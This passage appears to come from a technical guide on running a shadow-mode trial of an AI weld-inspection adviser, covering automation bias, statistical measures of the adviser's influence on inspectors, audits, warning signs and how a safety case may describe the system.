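During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that blamed unwarranted trust in the system's classification of targets, which it traced to training that put too little weight on independent checks. Supervisors of a shadow trial also shape operators' habits, mostly through what they measure and praise.

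The trial therefore needs an owner who does not manage the inspectors' output and would not gain from a decision to buy the system. A production manager whose bonus depends on welds per shift has a reason to welcome faster reading and to promote the adviser. The owner might report to the head of quality, and should be able to stop the visible stage without anyone else's agreement.

Responsibility should rest with named people. Stein describes experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following a procedure did not reduce errors. ONR and the Environment Agency also want end users of an AI system to have clear responsibilities. At the yard, each inspector is responsible for reading the film, and the owner is responsible for following up the adviser's mistakes. HFES considers it inappropriate to hold users accountable for the performance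 of a system whose limits they often can't know, and recommends that developers bear that liability.

During the visible stage, inspectors also need an easy way to report the adviser's errors. After signing, an inspector could mark a result as wrong, give the position on the film and add a one-sentence explanation. The report should go to the trial team and not to other inspectors, who might pick up their colleague's opinion of the adviser. Someone should answer every report within a week, because people stop reporting when they get no reply.

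The trial team can use these reports to discover types of error, but not to estimate how common they are. Inspectors will report many false flags and almost no wrong clearances, since they rarely notice a defect that they and the adviser have both missed. Some reports will also be mistaken, because the adviser is occasionally right to flag a weld that the inspector accepted. The team therefore has to wait for the reference result before it counts an error against the adviser.

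Participants in the 2023 nuclear workshops considered a panel of experts that decides what to do about possible defects in a plant, using an AI system's output as one of its sources. ONR and the Environment Agency report that it may also be useful for a panel member to represent the AI in the discussion. This person could tell the panel which version produced the result, how often such results are wrong and whether the case falls within the system's scope.

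In shadow mode, the person who presents the adviser's results belongs on the panel that reviews the trial. They must stay away from any panel that decides about live welds, because speaking there would let the adviser influence the decision. They could also become an advocate for the adviser. The yard can guard against that by choosing someone with no tie to the supplier, giving them no vote, and requiring them to present the adviser's worst errors before its successes.

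### How much distrust to teach

Participants in the same workshops recommended a "spirit of distrust", which makes most sense at the start of a trial, when nobody knows how the adviser performs on the site's own work. Distrust also does almost no harm during shadow mode, because nobody may act on the results and an inspector who disbelieves all of them makes the same decisions as before.

The harm comes later, if the yard adopts the adviser. If the adviser's errors are independent of the inspectors', it will flag about 3.6 of the 4 defective welds that inspectors accept each month. Participants in the aircraft-identification study rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. Inspectors who dismissed correct advice at that rate would let through about 19 defective welds a year that the adviser had flagged.

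A habit of dismissing flags may be hard to undo. Bahner and colleagues cite studies in which a single failure sharply reduced trust. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that bad experiences with an automated aid affected people more than good ones did. Inspectors in a visible stage will have many bad experiences with false flags.

Flags and clearances therefore call for different lessons. Inspectors will learn to doubt flags from experience alone, so the trainer has to counter that by showing them the few that were right. They will almost never see a clearance proved wrong, so they risk trusting clearances too much. The yard has to teach them to doubt clearances and keep refreshing that lesson. Bahner's students could hold separate attitudes to an aid's alarms and its diagnoses, which suggests that inspectors can learn to treat flags and clearances differently.

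In practice, "distrust" should mean checking. The workshops recommended distrust "initially", so someone has to decide when that period ends. The owner should base its end on the measured error rates and announce it with any decision to adopt the adviser. Inspectors should then practise again, on films where the adviser was right and the inspector was wrong. Even after adoption, the yard can start cautiously by letting the adviser's flags add checks to the routine process without letting its clearances remove any.

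## Checking whether the adviser is influencing decisions, and what to do next

Training and locked entries should weaken the adviser's influence on inspectors, but the yard still has to check that they have. The trial team compares how inspectors judge films when they can see the adviser's results with how they judge similar films when they can't. It can do this because the trial log holds a result for every film, even when the inspectors never saw it.

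### Measures of influence

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement on flagged films | *A* = flagged films that inspectors reject ÷ all flagged films |
| Revisions towards the adviser | *R* = first judgements changed to match the adviser ÷ first judgements that differed from it |
| Time per film | *T* = median reading time with results shown ÷ median reading time with results hidden |
| Detection ability | *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) |
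| Willingness to flag | *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)] |

The last two measures come from signal detection theory, with *c* and *Z* defined as in the word-puzzle experiment. *H* is the share of defective welds that inspectors reject, and *F* is the share of sound welds they reject. A higher *d*′ means inspectors are better at telling defective welds from sound ones, while a lower *c* means only that they reject welds more readily.

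A high *R* is not always a bad sign, because the adviser may have been right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error explained nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the staff. The team should therefore calculate *R* separately for cases where the reference result supports the adviser and cases where it doesn't.

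Under the yard's procedure, only a second inspector who hasn't seen the flag can revise a decision. That inspector is expected to report a defect on about 4 of the 101 accepted welds that the adviser flags each month. If the number climbs to 15, second inspectors can probably tell which films are flagged.

Reading time is most useful for films the adviser clears. If *T* falls well below 1 on those films, inspectors may be skimming them. A long queue or more practice could also speed up reading, so the hidden films used for comparison should come from the same weeks.

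The team should repeat all these measurements every month, because a check in the first week could miss a shift that is still growing. In the word-puzzle experiment, Benk and Miller found that people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their threshold further between the training and test phases, while people who had no AI or saw only evidence did not.

### A hidden month compared with a visible month

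In a hidden month, the yard's inspectors reject 33 of the 134 films that the adviser flags. In a later month with the same mix of work, they see each result beside the film, with instructions not to rely on it, and they reject 60 of 134. The shares are 24.6% and 44.8%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The team can test whether chance explains the difference:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

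Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *p* is the combined share (93 of 268), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are both 134. The resulting *z* is about 3.5. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The formula assumes that all 268 decisions are independent, although the same ten inspectors made them. Even if dependence between decisions doubled the variance, *z* would still be about 2.5.

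The adviser helping inspectors find more defects can explain only about 4 of the 27 extra rejections. It flags 36 defective welds a month, and inspectors already rejected about 32 of those without help. At least 23 of the extra rejections are therefore of sound welds, which the yard will repair unnecessarily.

Overall agreement would have been a poor measure of the adviser's influence. It rises only from 93.8% to 95.2% (*z* = 1.9), because most films show sound welds that both the inspector and the adviser pass.

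Suppose the reference results show that 2 of the 27 extra rejections were defects and 25 were sound welds, while rejections of cleared films stayed the same.

| | Hidden month | Visible month |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 40) | 36 | 38 |
| Sound welds rejected (of 1,960) | 20 | 45 |
| *d*′ for all films | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| *c* for all films | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| *d*′ for flagged films only | 3.5 | 2.2 |
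| *c* for flagged films only | 0.55 | −0.48 |

Across all films, inspectors seem as skilled as before and only more willing to reject. On flagged films, though, they have become much worse at telling defects from harmless marks. The overall figure hides this because flagged films are far more likely than cleared ones to show a defect, so even following flags blindly helps inspectors separate the two. The team should therefore calculate *d*′ and *c* separately for flagged films.

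This test is much weaker for clearances. Inspectors reject about 23 of the 1,866 films that the adviser clears, and that number would have to fall to 11 in a month before chance became an unlikely explanation. Seeded films, which are old films with known defects, give a better test. Each month, the team can place 40 that the adviser wrongly clears among the films to be inspected, half with the clearance hidden and half with it shown. If, over two months, inspectors found the defects in 36 of the 40 films with the clearance hidden but only 28 of the 40 with it shown, that would be fairly clear evidence that they were trusting clearances (*z* of about 2.2). The test needs 80 different films because an inspector may remember one from an earlier reading.

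### Showing results on a random part of the cases

Comparing two months can't rule out other changes, such as a new supervisor or a batch of difficult welds. A better design uses software to randomize, film by film, whether the inspector sees the adviser's result. The adviser still processes every film and logs its result, so the team can compare flagged films whose results were shown with flagged films from the same week whose results were hidden.

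*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether people who had been arrested should pay cash bail or go free on a signature. In a randomly chosen subset of the roughly 1,900 cases, the judge received risk scores and a recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5% when the judge did, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

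The judge was free to use the recommendations, so applying this result to shadow mode is an inference. Telling operators to ignore the recommendations might make the shift smaller. But the trial shows that randomizing whether recommendations are displayed can reveal a modest influence in real work, and that agreement can rise without decisions getting better.

Showing the adviser's results for a random half of the films also helps a yard that never finds out which of its rejected welds were sound. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced the same problem, because nobody can observe how a person held on bail would have behaved if released. The two halves contain about the same number of sound welds, so if inspectors accept 12 fewer sound welds in the half with results shown, they must have wrongly rejected about 12 more there. The yard needs to check only the welds it accepted.

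### Why one film can affect the next

Showing the adviser's results on a random subset of films can understate its influence if the same inspector reads films with and without results. An inspector who has seen the adviser flag forty faint lines may start rejecting faint lines on films where the result is hidden. Those films are then no longer a fair baseline for comparison.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of sample. After the AI's help ended, they still made more errors than people who had never had it, even on samples they had not seen before.

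*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) discusses a later study with 86 medical students, in which a simulated AI was right on most cases but wrong on one class of difficult ones. It separates two effects seen when students then worked without the AI: how accurate they were on the kinds of case the AI had got right, and how far they repeated its error. These effects can offset each other in an average, so an inspector influenced by the AI could look unaffected.

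The amount of exposure to advice may matter too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who follows advice more often after seeing it more often. In a simple version, the chance that the judge follows advice they would otherwise have rejected is *b* + *ap*, where *p* is the share of earlier cases with advice, *b* is the chance with almost no exposure, and *a* is the effect of exposure. A trial that shows advice on half the cases measures *b* + *a*/2, but showing it on every case would produce *b* + *a*.

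In the visible month, the yard's inspectors accepted 27 of the 101 flags they would otherwise have dismissed, or 27%. If *b* were 7% and *a* were 20%, a trial that showed half the results would have found only 17%. Showing results on a larger share of films narrows this gap but leaves fewer hidden films for comparison. But if inspectors grow tired of false flags, showing every result will influence them less than a trial that shows half suggests.

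Raji and Liu simulated these effects rather than observing them in real judges. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial looked for carry-over between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not detect an effect of the judge's average exposure, because it effectively reordered the cases, which leaves that average unchanged.

### Separating immediate effects from habit

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomises people instead of cases. Some people always see the algorithm's results, some never do, and others start or stop seeing them at staggered times.

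The table applies their four effects to invented figures for the fifth month of such a trial.

| Inspectors in month five | Flagged films they reject | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Have never seen results | 25% | Baseline |
| See results for the first time | 35% | Immediate effect: 10 points above baseline |
| Have seen results since month one | 45% | Global effect: 20 points above baseline, of which 10 come from habituation |
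| Saw results until month four | 30% | Skilling effect: 5 points above baseline |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A large immediate effect is a reason to change the display or the instructions, while a growing habituation effect is a reason to shorten periods of exposure or repeat training. The skilling effect shows whether hiding the results again would restore the inspectors' earlier judgement. In this example, hiding them would not restore it immediately.

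The yard's ten inspectors are just enough for a five-month trial of this kind, with one person on each schedule, but several of the comparisons would depend on a single inspector. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, their design had a smaller overall error than case-by-case randomisation only when there were enough decision-makers. It needed more than about 175 when carry-over was strong and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. Small sites are therefore often better off randomising by case and accepting some bias.

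As a compromise, the yard could randomly choose five inspectors who never see the adviser's results, and show the other five the results for a random half of their films. Comparing the second group's decisions with and without results shown gives the effect of the display on each film. Comparing their decisions on films with hidden results with those of the first group gives a rough estimate of carry-over. One group may be stricter than the other, so the team should compare each inspector with their own record from the hidden stage. The groups should also work separate shifts, because inspectors who talk can pass on their opinion of the adviser. Only about 34 flagged films a month would have their results shown, so the yard would need four months to collect 134.

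### An audit for selective citation

None of these comparisons would detect post-hoc justification, so the yard also has to read its files. For this second test, it uses the files from one month under the decide-first rule, when inspectors and the adviser agreed on 1,876 films and disagreed on 124. A random sample of 200 files would contain only about 12 disagreements, so the auditor draws 150 agreements and 50 disagreements, choosing at random within each group.

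The auditor reads the whole of each file, including letters to fabricators and comments that inspectors added after signing. Phrases such as "second check also clear" count as citations of the adviser's result. The standard sentence about the trial and the software's note that a flag prompted a second reading do not. The auditor shouldn't know which group a file belongs to before recording whether it cites the result.

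The auditor finds citations in 60 of the 150 agreements (40%) and 2 of the 50 disagreements (4%). The 36-percentage-point gap gives a *z* of about 4.8. Even allowing for the small number of disagreements, the true citation rate among them is unlikely to exceed about 14%. If inspectors mentioned results for completeness, the two rates would be similar.

Longer notes on difficult films can't explain the gap, because difficult films are probably more common among the disagreements, which would then have more citations. Inspectors had already locked their decisions, so the citations can't be the real reasons for them unless a result had leaked.

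In the sample, 62 of the 200 files (31%) cite the adviser. The auditor shouldn't report 31% as the rate for the whole month, because disagreements make up a quarter of the sample but only 6% of the month's films. Weighting the citation rates for agreements and disagreements by their shares of the month's films gives about 38%, or roughly 755 files. All but about five of those would cite a result that agreed with the decision.

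### Warning signs and responses

The trial team should set its limits before the visible stage begins, so nobody can later argue that a shift was too small to matter. The figures below would suit a yard of this size, but no study has established them.

| Warning sign | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reject 10 points more of the flagged films than in the hidden stage, and the reference results show few extra defects | They are following flags | Hide results again |
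| Inspectors find fewer seeded defects when a wrong clearance is showing, or read cleared films much faster | They are trusting clearances | Retrain, then hide results if the next month is no better |
| Locked first judgements move towards the adviser | A leak, or a habit from earlier films | Hide results, check the viewing log and close any leak |
| Files cite agreements much more often than disagreements | Selective citation | Correct the records, explain the rule again and repeat the audit |
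| Someone accepts or rejects a weld because of a result | The adviser is no longer in shadow mode | Hold the weld for a fresh reading and find out whether it has happened before |
| Unaided detection falls below the yard's standard, or someone has altered the logs | The routine process or the evidence has failed | Stop the trial |

Hiding the results removes the immediate influence, but habits may last longer, as they did in Vicente and Matute's experiments. The team should keep measuring until the inspectors' decisions return to their earlier pattern, and shouldn't treat the first month after the results are hidden as a new baseline.

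A follow-up to those experiments gives some support for retraining. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* again measured errors after the AI's help had ended, and reported that a warning reduced the bias people acquired from the AI. Skitka's results were less encouraging about warnings during use, so the yard should combine a warning with practice on the adviser's actual mistakes and then test whether behaviour has changed.

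To correct a record, the inspector adds a dated note stating what the decision was based on and leaves the original wording in place. If the inspector cited the adviser's result only after accepting the item, the note might read "I made the decision from the film alone and saw the adviser's result afterwards." An inspector who can't remember what the decision was based on should say so in the note, because a confident reconstruction would be another after-the-fact justification.

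When the yard stops the trial, it should switch off the display and arrange fresh readings of the critical welds it accepted during the affected period, about 190 for each month. If inspectors have been skimming cleared films, some defective welds may have left the yard. The new readings should be done by people who haven't seen the adviser's results.

### Figures that influence makes unusable

Once inspectors have followed the adviser, the team can no longer use their decisions to judge it. In the hidden month, the adviser flagged 33 of the 56 welds that inspectors rejected, or 59%. In the visible month, it flagged 60 of 83, or 72%. Anyone who scored the adviser against the inspectors would think it had improved, although it was no more accurate than before.

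The detection rate of 38 out of 40 in the visible month describes inspectors working with the adviser, so the yard can't present it as evidence of what they can do alone. The team also can't use that month to estimate how many defects the adviser would add. The adviser flagged about four defects that inspectors had accepted in the hidden month, but only two in the visible month, because inspectors had already followed its flags on the others. Reading times from the visible month can't serve as a baseline for time savings either.

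The adviser's detection and false-alarm rates are still usable if they come from independent reference results and the yard recorded each weld's condition before repair.

The team should mark figures as affected from the first day inspectors saw the adviser's results, not from the day it noticed a shift. It should also keep decisions the adviser influenced out of any training data. Otherwise the developer could train the next version to treat the current version's false alarms as real defects.

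### Conditions for a formal advisory role

A shadow run is a natural first phase when introducing AI gradually. In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency found that sites should phase in AI that could affect safety, security or the environment. Participants discussing plant inspection considered using the system first as an adviser, which recommends items to inspect, and later as a supervisor, which clears items without anyone inspecting them. They also suggested gaining experience on equipment with no safety significance. How cautious each phase should be depends on the system's authority, the consequences of failure and whether the system keeps learning.

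The yard could require six things before it lets inspectors act on the adviser's results.

1. The adviser has passed a detection test, chosen in advance, on films from the hidden stage.
2. A comparison with reference results shows that the routine process works better with the adviser in its proposed role, at a cost the yard accepts.
3. Three consecutive monthly audits have found no selective citation.
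4. A new hazard analysis covers the advisory role, including lost skills. ONR and the Environment Agency want a separate analysis for each way of deploying a system.
5. A written procedure states what inspectors may do after a flag, and no clearance removes a check.
6. Someone with no interest in the purchase approves the change and can reverse it.

The second condition may determine which role the adviser gets. Showing its results to the first inspector helped catch two more defects a month but caused 25 unnecessary repairs. Sending flagged films to a second inspector who can't see the flags would catch about three more defects and require around four repeat tests. On these figures, the yard should use flags to trigger second readings and keep the results off the first inspector's screen.

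The adviser's role also affects how demanding its detection test needs to be. The yard's adviser will almost certainly fail a test against the industry's 90% standard, and that failure should prevent it from replacing a reader. If it can only add checks, the yard could justify a lower standard, because inspectors still read every film. The yard must choose that standard before it sees the results.

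A site doesn't have to move to a more automated phase. Poursoltan and colleagues say that greater automation is not inherently the goal, and their options after an evaluation include narrowing a system's use, suspending it and withdrawing it.

### Relaxing controls as evidence builds up

In its 2026 report, ONR says that operators who are very uncertain about an AI component's reliability should generally begin with stricter controls. As they learn from operation, they may safely reduce or remove controls that turn out to be unnecessarily burdensome. ONR adds that sites may need to design in this flexibility from the start.

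A run of clean checks is weaker evidence for relaxing a control than it looks. If second inspectors read 300 accepted films that the adviser cleared and find no defects, the yard can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such films are defective. That limit is well above the 0.21% of accepted welds that are defective without the adviser. To show a rate below 0.2%, the yard would need about 1,500 readings with no defect, which would take 15 months at 100 a month. It would need more to allow for defects that the second inspector misses.

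The yard should relax one control at a time, so it can tell which change caused any later problem. It could drop the extra second readings of cleared films first, once the numbers are good enough. It should drop seeded films and unaided shifts last, because without them it would struggle to notice that inspectors had become less watchful.

### Returning to the hidden stage after an update

ONR says not every change requires full revalidation, and recommends assessing the likely impact of each one. The yard can start by running the old and new versions on several thousand stored films. If every result is identical and the developer confirms that only the display has changed, the visible stage can continue. If the model, its alarm threshold or its image processing has changed, the new version goes back to the hidden stage until it passes the detection test.

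Changes around the adviser can matter as much as changes to the model. ONR and the Environment Agency list ageing components, lighting and temperature among the things that can alter an AI system's performance. The yard should treat a new film scanner or an unfamiliar weld material the same way it treats a new model. If a site moves an AI system to a new phase of operation, the two regulators say the site should assume that the existing training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise.

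A yard that already uses the adviser can keep the old version in use, provided it is still safe, while the new version runs with its advice hidden from the inspectors. The old version's advice will influence the inspectors' decisions, so the team must score the new version against independent reference results.

### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is the documented argument that an installation is safe enough to operate. During a shadow run, its argument should be that the routine process meets its existing standard without the adviser. It shouldn't include the adviser as a further layer of protection, even if the adviser's logged results look good, because nobody is supposed to act on them.

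If the yard also claims that the adviser doesn't affect the routine process, it needs evidence about the adviser's effect on people as well as its wiring. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, calls for "a tangible argument for non-interference" when a site claims that an AI system has no impact on safety functions. It adds that frequent false alarms, even from a system with no safety role, can strain operators.

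A test that finds no significant influence doesn't prove that none exists. If inspectors had rejected 36 of the 134 flagged films in the visible month instead of 60, the rejection rate would have differed from the hidden month's by only 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 13. To rule out a rise of more than 5 points, even if the two rates were equal, the yard would need about 580 flagged films with results shown and 580 with results hidden, which would take more than four months of each. The safety case should state the largest influence consistent with the data and explain why the routine process could tolerate it.

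The case should present the adviser's detection rate with equal care. The 2023 workshops concluded that nobody could yet make a numerical reliability claim for an AI component, while the nuclear weld project has a numerical detection target. The two are compatible if the yard treats the figure as a test result for one version of the adviser on one range of films, not as a guarantee of how it will perform on next year's films.

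If the yard later adopts the adviser, the safety case can describe how much the whole inspection process improved in trials. But where a failure could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency would want the site to assume that the AI component's probability of failure is 1 until there are better ways to assess its uncertainty. For critical welds, the safety case must therefore hold even if the adviser misses every defect. The best evidence for this is the inspectors' detection rate on unaided shifts.
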